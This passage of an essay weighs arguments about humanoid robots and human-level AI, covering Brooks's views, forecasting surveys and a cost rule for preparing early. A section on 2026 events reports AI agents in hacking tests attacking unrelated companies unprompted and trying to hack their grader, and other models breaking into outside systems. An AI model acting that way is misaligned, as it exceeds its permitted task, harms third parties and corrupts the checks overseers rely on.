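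The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In a comment on Brooks's essay, a robotics researcher who signed himself Oliver pointed out that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet found another way to light the match in under half a minute. With practice she might have become nearly as quick as before. He added that his laboratory's soft robot hands can handle objects without any sensors. Another reader mentioned a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out the right object. The bag is a much better example than the match because a camera can't make up for the lack of touch there.

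Line 1 is historically accurate. Speech systems usually start from recordings that engineers have cut into overlapping slices, each about a fortieth of a second long, with the sound in each slice separated by pitch. Telephone companies had developed such methods to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. The 2012 image network had a built-in bias towards patterns that recur across a picture. LLMs receive text in pieces called tokens, with about 50,000 different tokens for English. GPT-3 first turns each token into 12,288 numbers.

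But this shows only that the engineering helped, and learning may be possible without it. Since 2020 researchers have trained image networks with much less built-in structure, and with enough pictures these match or beat the older kind. Some speech systems now learn from the raw sound wave. So more data can replace some of the engineers' work. Line 3 is harder to overcome, because a network can't learn from data that nobody has recorded.

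Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Their networks usually map current sensor readings directly to the robot's next action. People seem to follow a plan, such as finding the keys and then turning them the right way round, and use touch to adjust each step. He offers this as an observation from experience and research on touch, and does not say how a robot would learn such plans.

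In his replies to readers, he said that training on ordinary cameras won't be enough for full human dexterity. He also made a stronger claim, which is easier to test, that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period."

### How robots learn now

Many of the newest robots run a vision-language-action model, which uses the same kind of network as an LLM:

1. The network receives pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction, such as "fill the teapot".
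2. It turns both into lists of numbers.
3. Where an LLM would produce the next word, it produces the robot's next movements, often about a second's worth.
4. The robot makes those movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Developers usually start with a network that has already learned something about objects such as teapots from text and pictures. Then a person does the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until the robot's movements resemble the operator's. A well-known weakness of this method is that a small error can put the robot in a position that never came up in the demonstrations, so it has no example of what to do next.

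Simulation works best for walking. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot practise and earn rewards for staying upright. Developers vary the friction of the floor and the weight of the limbs so that the skill will carry over to a real robot. Simulation has been less useful for hands, because cloth, food and rubber fingertips are hard to simulate accurately.

Video of people at work is a cheaper source of examples. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. It calls the transfer of skill from human to robot hands "fundamentally a scaling phenomenon", meaning that more data brings more dexterity. That contradicts Brooks, though NVIDIA sells the chips used for such training. Fu's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026), is less optimistic. Fu writes that robots do not yet benefit from scale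 as language models do, and that robot data is expensive. Brooks made a similar point in May 2025, saying that robot companies have to pay people to produce their data. NVIDIA and Brooks could both be partly right if more data helps but nobody can afford enough of it.

Remote operation can also show whether a robot's body or its control system is at fault. The operator usually sees what is happening but feels little or nothing through the robot's hands. If she can still fold a shirt with them, the task doesn't require a sense of touch, and a robot that can't do it on its own has a control problem. If neither she nor the robot can find the keys in a bag, the robot probably needs better hands. Because the operator works through a screen and a set of controls, a machine that could learn all desk work should be able to learn her job too. Human-level AI would then make robots at least as capable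 as remotely operated ones are today, provided it could react quickly enough.

Yann LeCun thinks the control system is the main problem. He said at MIT in 2025 that most humanoid companies have "no idea how to make their robots smart enough to be generally useful", according to AIgazine's *LeCun Slams Humanoid AI Hype, Calls for World Models*. He accepted that humanoids can do narrow factory jobs, but thought household robots would need major breakthroughs in AI. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* likewise attributes the problem to a lack of physical intuition rather than a lack of hardware. If this is right, adding touch sensors to today's robots would help less than Brooks's essay suggests.

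### Eleven tasks out of fifteen

Benjie Holson, Brooks's colleague at Robust.AI, published the best test of Brooks's stronger claim in September 2025. His "Humanoid Olympic Games" listed fifteen chores, from opening a door with a round knob to hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. Brooks recommended the list in his essay and agreed completely with Holson that robots trained by demonstration were held back by having no sense of touch and little control of their fingers.

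Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. Within about three months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. It washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-poop bag. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter or putting a key in a lock would require force sensors, but the robots had none. The network can judge the force from wrist-camera images of the knife bending and the bread squashing. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do.

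This counts against Brooks's stronger claim, because a current approach learned most of the tasks on a list he had endorsed. It also weakens line 3 of his argument, since a camera can record some of what a hand would feel. But the simple grippers are evidence for his view that useful robots won't need human-like hands. And Holson doubts that the robot could repeat its successes on a different table, in different light or with a different sock. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. If one task in one room takes a day to record, recording enough data for three such steps would take about a thousand days.

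A robot may also need several attempts to produce one good video, so eleven completed tasks don't show how often it succeeds. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini Robotics (March 2025), a vision-language-action model, does give success rates. After 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each of six difficult tasks, a pair of robot arms succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average. They succeeded in every attempt at packing a lunch box, a task that took more than two minutes. A robot that did fifty chores a day with a 79 per cent success rate would fail at ten or eleven of them. Google has released newer versions, but even a much better rate would be too low for a home.

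Brooks says in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 per cent of the time. Each further nine, starting with 99.99 per cent, takes another ten years. At 99.9 per cent, a robot doing fifty chores a day would fail about once in three weeks. The standard is hard to meet because errors build up over the steps of a chore, just as LeCun argues they do over the words of an LLM's answer.

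To complete a twenty-step chore 99.9 per cent of the time, a robot would have to get each step right about 99.995 per cent of the time. Testing whether it is that reliable also takes a long time. A robot that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure, so a company would need roughly 3,000 successes in a row to be fairly confident that its robot does better than 99.9 per cent.

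Brooks bases the ten-year rule on experience with his own companies' robots rather than a survey, but self-driving cars fit it. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Under the rule, chores that robots first managed in late 2025 would become reliable in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, which would be 2032.

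### Robots at work

Humanoids already do some paid work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 metal parts, or about one every 50 seconds. The forearm failed more often than any other component, which is consistent with Brooks's complaint that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. The same month, Agility Robotics reported that its humanoid, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia.

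These figures are evidence of endurance rather than general ability, because both robots repeated much the same task for months. They are also small compared with the roughly 4.7 million ordinary industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted in factories in 2024.

Home robots are further behind. *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Tim Fernholz's New York Times profile of Brooks, reports that the start-up 1X offered its humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 with delivery in 2026. Employees would control the robot remotely when it couldn't manage alone, partly to teach it new tasks. This means a stranger who can see into the buyer's house would do some of the housework. Executives at Boston Dynamics, which has built humanoids since 2013, are also doubtful. In Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), its chief strategy officer, Marc Theermann, says he isn't sure the company even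 believes in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future".

### Falling over

Brooks's other objection is that a walking robot of human size is dangerous to stand near. Small humanoids seem safe enough, but the danger grows much faster than the height. If a robot becomes twice as tall and keeps its proportions and materials, it is also twice as wide and twice as deep, so its mass grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The energy that it releases when it falls flat is roughly

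> E = mgh

where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling every dimension multiplies *m* by 8 and *h* by 2, so the energy grows by a factor of 16. A robot 90 centimetres tall that weighs 10 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 44 joules. One of 1.8 metres and 80 kilograms releases about 706.

Brooks gives a factor of eight for the energy that the motors supply to keep the robot upright. This is different from the energy of the fall, so his figure doesn't contradict the one above. But he derives it from *F* = *ma*, which shows only that eight times the mass needs eight times the *force* for the same acceleration. Energy is force times distance, so if the larger robot's leg also swings twice as far, the energy is again 16 times as great. The factor is eight only if the limbs of both robots reach the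 same speed. Brooks adds that the larger robot may need thicker legs, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold. Thicker legs would make the robot heavier still.

A falling humanoid robot releases about as much energy as a falling adult of the same height and weight, but the adult's body is soft and people usually try to avoid landing on anyone. Human legs also store energy in their tendons and nearly walk by themselves, whereas current humanoids have stiff limbs and stay upright by making fast, powerful corrections with their motors. If a correction fails, a metal leg is already moving at speed. A reader asked Brooks why the robot couldn't cut the power when it senses a fall, and he answered that the leg would still hit you "like an axe". He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, although Fernholz reports the distance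 as three feet.

But a robot doesn't have to keep the same proportions and materials as it grows. Neo is about 1.68 metres tall but weighs only 30 kilograms, so on the same assumptions its fall would release about 250 joules, roughly a third as much as the 80-kilogram robot's. 1X says Neo's mechanisms also make it "uniquely safe and compliant around people". However, a light robot may be a poor support for a frail person who leans on it, and Brooks thinks elderly people will need to lean on robots. Holson would put the arms and head on wheels, since a robot with legs falls over if it loses power. Wheels solve much of the problem on one floor of a house, but ordinary wheels don't climb stairs.

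Factories can keep people and robots apart, which is how regulators usually deal with powerful machines. In a comment on Brooks's essay, a reader who appeared to speak for Agility defended a 24-month plan for an industrial robot that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks told him not to expect it soon. Aaron Prather, who works on robotics at the standards body ASTM International, told Fernholz that humanoids aren't inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, and that remotely operated ones in homes are "new territory". Holson suspects that companies hope to make robots so valuable that society will tolerate the danger, as it does with cars.

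### Price and appearance

Brooks doesn't expect humanoids to become cheap the way computers did. Chips can keep shrinking because they only handle information, but a robot that lifts a suitcase needs motors strong enough to lift it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be, so prices could fall at most fourfold. A fourfold drop would bring Neo's price to $5,000.

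The comparison with chips is fair, but price depends on more than size. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) lists parts that became cheap because other industries made them in huge numbers, such as phone cameras and the motors and batteries in electric scooters. Mass production could make humanoids cheaper too, without making them smaller. How much useful work a robot does may matter more than its purchase price. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs about $11 a day before repairs and electricity, which is cheap if it does several hours of housework a day but expensive if it does only one small task, such as folding a towel.

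Another of Brooks's rules is that "the visual appearance of a robot makes a promise about what it can do", and customers will reject a robot that can do less than its appearance suggests. His Roomba is a flat disk, so nobody expects it to wash windows or climb stairs. His Packbot, a military robot with tracks like a small tank, looks as if it can cross rubble, and it did so after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. A humanoid looks as if it can do whatever a person can, so it could disappoint customers even if it had skills that would make a wheeled cart a success.

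The rule is about whether people will accept a robot, not what engineers can build. It applies best to homes, where buyers have little besides a robot's shape to judge it by. A warehouse manager can measure how many containers a robot moves per hour and ignore its shape. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Fernholz that he disagreed with Brooks on this point because a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. That is a good answer for Agility, but not for companies that promise investors a replacement for every manual worker.

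Chris Paxton, a robotics and AI researcher, wrote that he disagreed with Brooks's essay. According to Fernholz, other researchers reply that if video isn't enough, they can add touch sensors or use the measurements a robot makes of itself while a person operates it. Brooks wouldn't object to that, since his essay praises an MIT project in which a person's gloved hand steers a robot hand with touch sensors. He and these researchers differ more over how long this will take. Fernholz adds that nobody knows whether such methods will be cheap enough.

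### Whether any of this makes it impossible

The arguments about touch and control are objections to one method, training on video alone, and the results on Holson's list suggest that even this method will achieve more than Brooks expected. Making robots reliable takes time and money, and engineers can reduce the danger from falls with lighter bodies or wheels. Falls may still leave full-size walking robots commercially unattractive for decades, especially if wheeled robots can do most of the same work.

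None of these obstacles is a reason to think a capable humanoid is impossible in principle, and Brooks doesn't claim that it is. A human hand weighs less than half a kilogram, heals itself and lasts for decades, so it is an existence proof of the kind Brooks uses for minds. People may still be unable to make one from motors and rubber, or may find that a gripper is good enough. Brooks expects plenty of robots called "humanoid" within fifteen years, many with wheels and two-fingered grippers. He told Fernholz that people won't create artificial intelligence itself for another 300 years, which implies that he thinks even that is possible.

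## How to plan when possibility and date are uncertain

People have to decide whether to prepare for human-level AI before anyone has settled whether it can exist. Brooks puts it 300 years away, while some researchers think it is already here, and a planner who waits for them to agree has in effect chosen to do nothing. The planner needs a rough estimate of the chance that human-level AI will arrive within the years the plan covers, and that estimate has to allow for the possibility that it never arrives.

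### Forecasts that leave room for "never"

A survey that asks only when human-level AI will arrive gives respondents no way to say it never will. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). In spring 2026, it avoided this problem by asking for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. It defines AGI strictly, as a system that is on sale, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

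According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. For the experts, the chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

> 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. The same method gives about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065.

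The other 20 per cent covers more than the possibility that AGI is impossible. It includes futures in which AGI arrives after 2100, a war or a ban stops people from building it, or a system does all the work but costs six times as much as a person. The panelists might also fail to agree. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticised an earlier question to the same panel because it asked what panelists would say, not what would happen. The two answers can differ a lot, because a panelist who gives an outcome a 60 per cent chance may expect almost everybody to agree about it afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

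The 40 per cent is approximate because it multiplies two medians. Suppose three experts give AGI a 90, 80 and 30 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 18, 40 and 27 per cent, with a median of 27. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, so the error could be considerable.

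The panel may also be too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest software task an AI could complete 80 per cent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when something will be feasible, not when people will adopt it, and tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the latest survey, from December 2024, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50 per cent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, down from 2061 in the 2016 survey. When asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave 2098, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026)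 reports. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so wide. In 2023 it was even wider, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

AI Impacts fits a curve to each survey respondent's answers and averages the curves. These curves always reach 100 per cent eventually, so someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible is counted as expecting it very late. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. Pooling both questions from the 2023 survey gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range still hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave anything from 1 to 60 per cent for 2048.

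Other groups expect it sooner. In February 2026, 59 people who work on catastrophic risks gave a median year of 2033, though people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that forecasters on the website Metaculus may have a similar bias. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and let them answer "never". According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and four people (3.9 per cent) said that it can't be achieved. The 3.9 per cent is a share of respondents and can't be read as the probability that AGI is impossible, because the other 99 may each have had some doubt.

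### When a proof of impossibility may be wrong

Suppose somebody reads an argument that human-level AI is impossible and finds it convincing. She still shouldn't plan on a chance of zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

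> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one in a thousand of disaster if it is, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, but nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning.

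A proof of impossibility is the case in which P(X | A) is zero. Take a reader who is 90 per cent confident in the proof and who would give human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2050 if the proof failed. Her chance for 2050 is

> 0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

or 5 per cent. The 50 per cent is a guess. Somebody who thinks the job would be very hard even without the proof might say 10 per cent, which leaves 1 per cent overall.

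To be even 90 per cent confident in Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the mind is too complex to model, a reader would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each of its five premises, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.9. Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable may have no errors in its calculations, but if Guerzhoy is right, it models the wrong problem.

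A second argument that human-level AI is impossible would lower the estimate further if it were independent of the first. If two independent arguments are each 90 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent, and the chance of human-level AI by 2050 falls to 0.5 per cent. But those two arguments aren't fully independent, because both assume that a human-level machine would have to copy people, and both fail if it only has to do the work people do.

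Very low estimates need the same adjustment as proofs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks the arrival of AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less into necessary steps and multiplies their probabilities. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Ten steps with a 60 per cent chance each give 0.6 per cent, while ten with an 80 per cent chance each give 11 per cent. If there is a one in five chance that the breakdown is misleading, and a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2043 in that case, an estimate of 1 per cent rises to nearly 6 per cent. The adjustment also lowers very high estimates, so it applies equally to people who are sure that human-level AI is close.

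### A rule for preparing now

A simple rule connects these chances to a decision. Prepare now if

> C < p × H × s

where *C* is the cost of preparing and *p* is the chance that human-level AI arrives within the planning period. *H* is the average harm it would do if nobody had prepared, counting the cases in which it does none. *s* is the share of that harm that only early action can prevent. If people could start later and prevent the harm just as well, it doesn't count towards *s*.

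Suppose the planning period runs to 2050, the harm is £1,000 billion and early action alone can prevent a tenth of it. These figures and those in the table are illustrative.

| Belief | Chance by 2050 if the belief is right | Confidence in the belief | Chance by 2050 if it is wrong | Overall chance | Most worth spending now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 90% | 50% | 5% | £5 billion |
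| Possible but distant | 2% | 80% | 50% | about 12% | about £12 billion |
| Possible and near | 95% | 80% | 50% | 86% | £86 billion |

All three people should support a programme that costs £2 billion. At £10 billion, the person who believes human-level AI is impossible should no longer support the programme, and at £50 billion, only the person who expects human-level AI soon should. So the dispute over possibility affects how much to spend, but a person has to be almost certain that human-level AI is impossible before even a cheap programme fails the test.

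The harm, and the share of it that early action would prevent, are harder to estimate than the date. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. AI researchers have no track record of forecasting such events, so the figure measures opinion.

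The nearest evidence for the share is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. If things continued as they were, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. With cost-effective safeguards, only five were still above 10 per cent. The chances shouldn't be added together because the categories overlap, as GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes. The experts evidently think that action helps, but they weren't estimating *s*, the share of the benefit that would be lost by starting later.

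### Lead time

How much people lose by waiting depends mainly on lead time, which is how long a safeguard takes to prepare. If they will have two years' warning, they can wait to start on a safeguard that takes six months, but not on one that takes ten years.

How much a safeguard depends on early action can matter more than the dispute over whether human-level AI is possible. Suppose half of the £1,000 billion harm can be prevented only by starting a slow safeguard early, while for a quick safeguard the figure is 2 per cent. Someone who doubts that human-level AI is possible, and gives it a 5 per cent chance, should be willing to spend up to £25 billion now on the slow safeguard, whereas someone who expects it soon, and gives it an 86 per cent chance, should spend no more than about £17 billion now on the quick one.

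Lead time also determines which dates matter. Say a safeguard takes thirteen years, perhaps because it needs specialists who are still at school. If people start now, it will be ready in about 2039, and if they wait five years, in about 2044. The delay matters only if human-level AI arrives between those dates, since any earlier the safeguard wouldn't be ready even without the delay, and any later it would be ready despite it. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the chance that human-level AI will have arrived rises from about 20 per cent in 2039 to 40 per cent in 2050. If it rises evenly, the chance of arrival in those five years is about 9 per cent. Someone who is certain that human-level AI will come, but expects it in 2200, can reasonably leave this safeguard for much later.

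Planners may have less warning than they expect if AI speeds up its own development. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts put the chance that six years of recent progress could soon fit into two at 20 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 8 per cent. The report concludes that this uncertainty creates "extreme planning challenges", because decades of progress could happen in years. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, who agreed that AI systems could come to improve themselves repeatedly but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Work on a safeguard that takes ten years to put in place has to begin before researchers settle these disagreements.

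### Objections to the rule

A large enough harm can make the rule recommend almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that he will almost certainly never deliver. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the smaller the chance that should worry us, replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but since there is no plausible way it could, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

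If human-level AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving, and a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people if it does, a programme that removes 1 per cent of that danger saves an expected 400,000 lives. That is enough to justify an enormous budget, even for a sceptic. The 1 per cent is the figure to challenge, because nobody has measured it. A programme could also increase the danger, for instance by driving research into secrecy, and some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that certain remedies might do more harm than the problems they were meant to solve. If a programme is as likely to increase the danger as to reduce it by the same amount, its expected saving is zero and can't justify the spending, however large the possible disaster.

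Early plans may also fit the wrong technology. Someone who prepared in 1965 for machines that follow explicit rules would have been poorly prepared for LLMs. Playtech reports that 52.4 per cent of researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, today's systems are an uncertain guide. This risk of a mismatch lowers *s*. If a plan has only a one-in-four chance of fitting the technology that arrives, the believer in impossibility should cut her limit from £5 billion to £1.25 billion. She should also prefer preparations that would be useful whatever the method, such as training people to investigate accidents.

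Preparation also takes money and skilled people away from present needs. The rule can allow for this if *C* includes the good that the same resources would have done elsewhere. If a pound spent on hospitals does three pounds' worth of good, *C* for a £2 billion programme is £6 billion, and the believer in impossibility should now reject it. But some preparation is useful even if human-level AI never comes. The 272 experts expected cyberattacks and false information to be among the most severe harms by 2030. Protection against these already has value, which the planner can subtract from *C*.

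### Plans that start at a warning sign

Another option is to agree now on a warning sign and on what to do when it appears. This should appeal to someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, because if she is right, the sign may never appear and most of the money for the response will stay unspent. Someone who expects human-level AI soon gets a firm commitment without having to argue further about dates.

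The sign has to come early enough to leave time for the safeguard. Suppose the danger begins when AI systems can do software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, and the safeguard takes three years to put in place. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's 50 per cent time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, doubling about every five months. At that rate it grows about 160-fold in three years, so work on the safeguard would have to start when the horizon was about an hour. GPT-5 was already well past that. The trend may not continue, but anyone who waits for a system that can do month-long tasks is relying on it to slow down.

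People should also decide in advance how to measure the outcome. Brooks counted taxis with remote helpers as driverless for one prediction but not for another, and only his reputation was at stake. A company with a product to launch would have a stronger reason to reinterpret a result. An agreement based on a test like ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the harness, since the harness alone can greatly change a model's score.

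Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a preset sign of this kind, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet the definition. By November 2026 its AI system, Claude, was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that the company merged. That figure alone doesn't show how much faster research is going, because people may still have to do the slowest parts. Anthropic also wrote the definition and measures whether it has been met. One of the most common worries that Field and colleagues heard was that AI would speed up progress out of public view, where outsiders couldn't see a warning sign.

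If the warning before human-level AI arrives is likely to be too short to prepare a safeguard, people can pay to shorten the preparation time. Designing the safeguard, drafting the rules and training a small team in advance might cost £100 million and reduce a ten-year job to four years. That money is lost if human-level AI never arrives, but people can delay the expensive part of the job until they see a sign that it is four years away, instead of needing ten years' warning.

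## What each position asks people to do now

The planning rule helps people decide how much to spend on preparing for human-level AI, but not what to spend it on. Landgrebe and Smith, Brooks, and Amodei all advise people on what to do now, but some of their advice doesn't follow from their views on whether human-level AI is possible or when it might arrive.

### Impossible: AI without fear

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people can use AI wherever it works without fearing that it will turn on them, because a machine can't have a will and whatever a program does goes back to what some person intended. Their book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) contrasts it with Elon Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years on its way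 to becoming "an immortal dictator".

Their argument doesn't justify this much comfort, because a program can do harm without having a will. The WannaCry worm of 2017, a simple program written by a person, copied itself from computer to computer and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

Landgrebe and Smith should also worry more than most people about relying too much on machines. If they are right, testing a program on past cases can never show that it will cope with a new kind of case. A hospital that let a program set drug doses could not know from past tests whether the doses were still safe after its patients or medicines changed. So anyone who accepts their argument should want people to check a machine's work in every job where mistakes could do serious harm.

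The summer of 2026 made "without fear" harder to defend. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which were unrelated to the task, and that they also tried to hack the program grading them. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems too, and some of the organisations targeted that summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Amodei says that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. But a break-in still seriously harms the company, and these happened without any agreement that the agents were human-level.

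Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the agents wanted nothing, and that the companies had tested dangerous software behind weak barriers. That is a good reason to hold the companies responsible. But the software is just as dangerous if it wants nothing, and people defending a network need the same protection against it.

### Distant: work on problems that are already here

Brooks thinks people waste effort on fears about machines that won't exist for centuries. In his essay on seven mistakes about AI, he also argues that such machines won't take anyone by surprise. He expects grumpy or annoying machines to come first, then more belligerent ones, before any that want to destroy us. People will adjust both the machines and the world as they go.

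Brooks would rather see work on problems whose timing we know, such as the growing number of old people. He wrote in July 2026 that he had been far too optimistic in 2018, when he expected funders to start paying for basic research on robots that help people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed. He hasn't seen a robot do any of these tasks reliably. He expects most people who are now between 40 and 65 to have no care workers when they need them at the end of their lives.

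Brooks complains about AI hype and the neglect of research on robots for the elderly, but he doesn't show that one causes the other. If people spent less on AI safety, the money might not go to these robots. Hype is more likely than fear to have caused the neglect, since investors spend far more on building AI than anyone spends on making it safe. Some of the money now going into humanoid robots might otherwise have paid for simpler machines that lift people out of bed.

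In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued against the view that it is too early to worry. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait forty-nine years before starting work on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe there.

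The asteroid comparison is weaker than it looks, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path, whereas people preparing for human-level AI know neither when it will arrive nor what it will be like. The Mars comparison fits this uncertainty better. Settlers will need air whatever kind of spaceship they use, and people will likewise need ways to test what a machine can do, and to stop it, whatever method its builders use.

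Russell also recalls that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reason to distrust an expert who says that something is centuries away. But physicists have also been expecting fusion power for decades, which is an equally good reason to doubt predictions that something is close.

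Brooks expected annoying machines to come first and advised adjusting when they appeared. AI agents now cheat on tests and break into companies. If that counts as annoying, he was right, and someone who accepted his reason for waiting in 2017 should now want to spend money on adjusting.

### Gradual: resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and, like Brooks, expect businesses to take decades to reorganise around AI. They don't argue that human-level AI is impossible. They think people can keep control of very capable systems by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do without permission.

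One of their examples is a request for a persuasive email. A model can't tell whether the email is for advertising or for fraud, because the text might be the same in both cases. The signs of fraud are in the sender's address, the link or the bank transfer. They conclude that most of the protection should come from email filters, browsers and banks, and that training the model to refuse offers only limited protection.

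Their main recommendation is resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it without having predicted which shock would come. They sort the measures into four groups:

- general strengths of a society, such as a free press and working institutions;
- the groundwork for good policy, such as research on AI risks and openness from developers;
- measures that help whatever happens to AI, such as incident reports, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
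- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent one harder to control, such as encouraging competition and releasing models for anyone to use.

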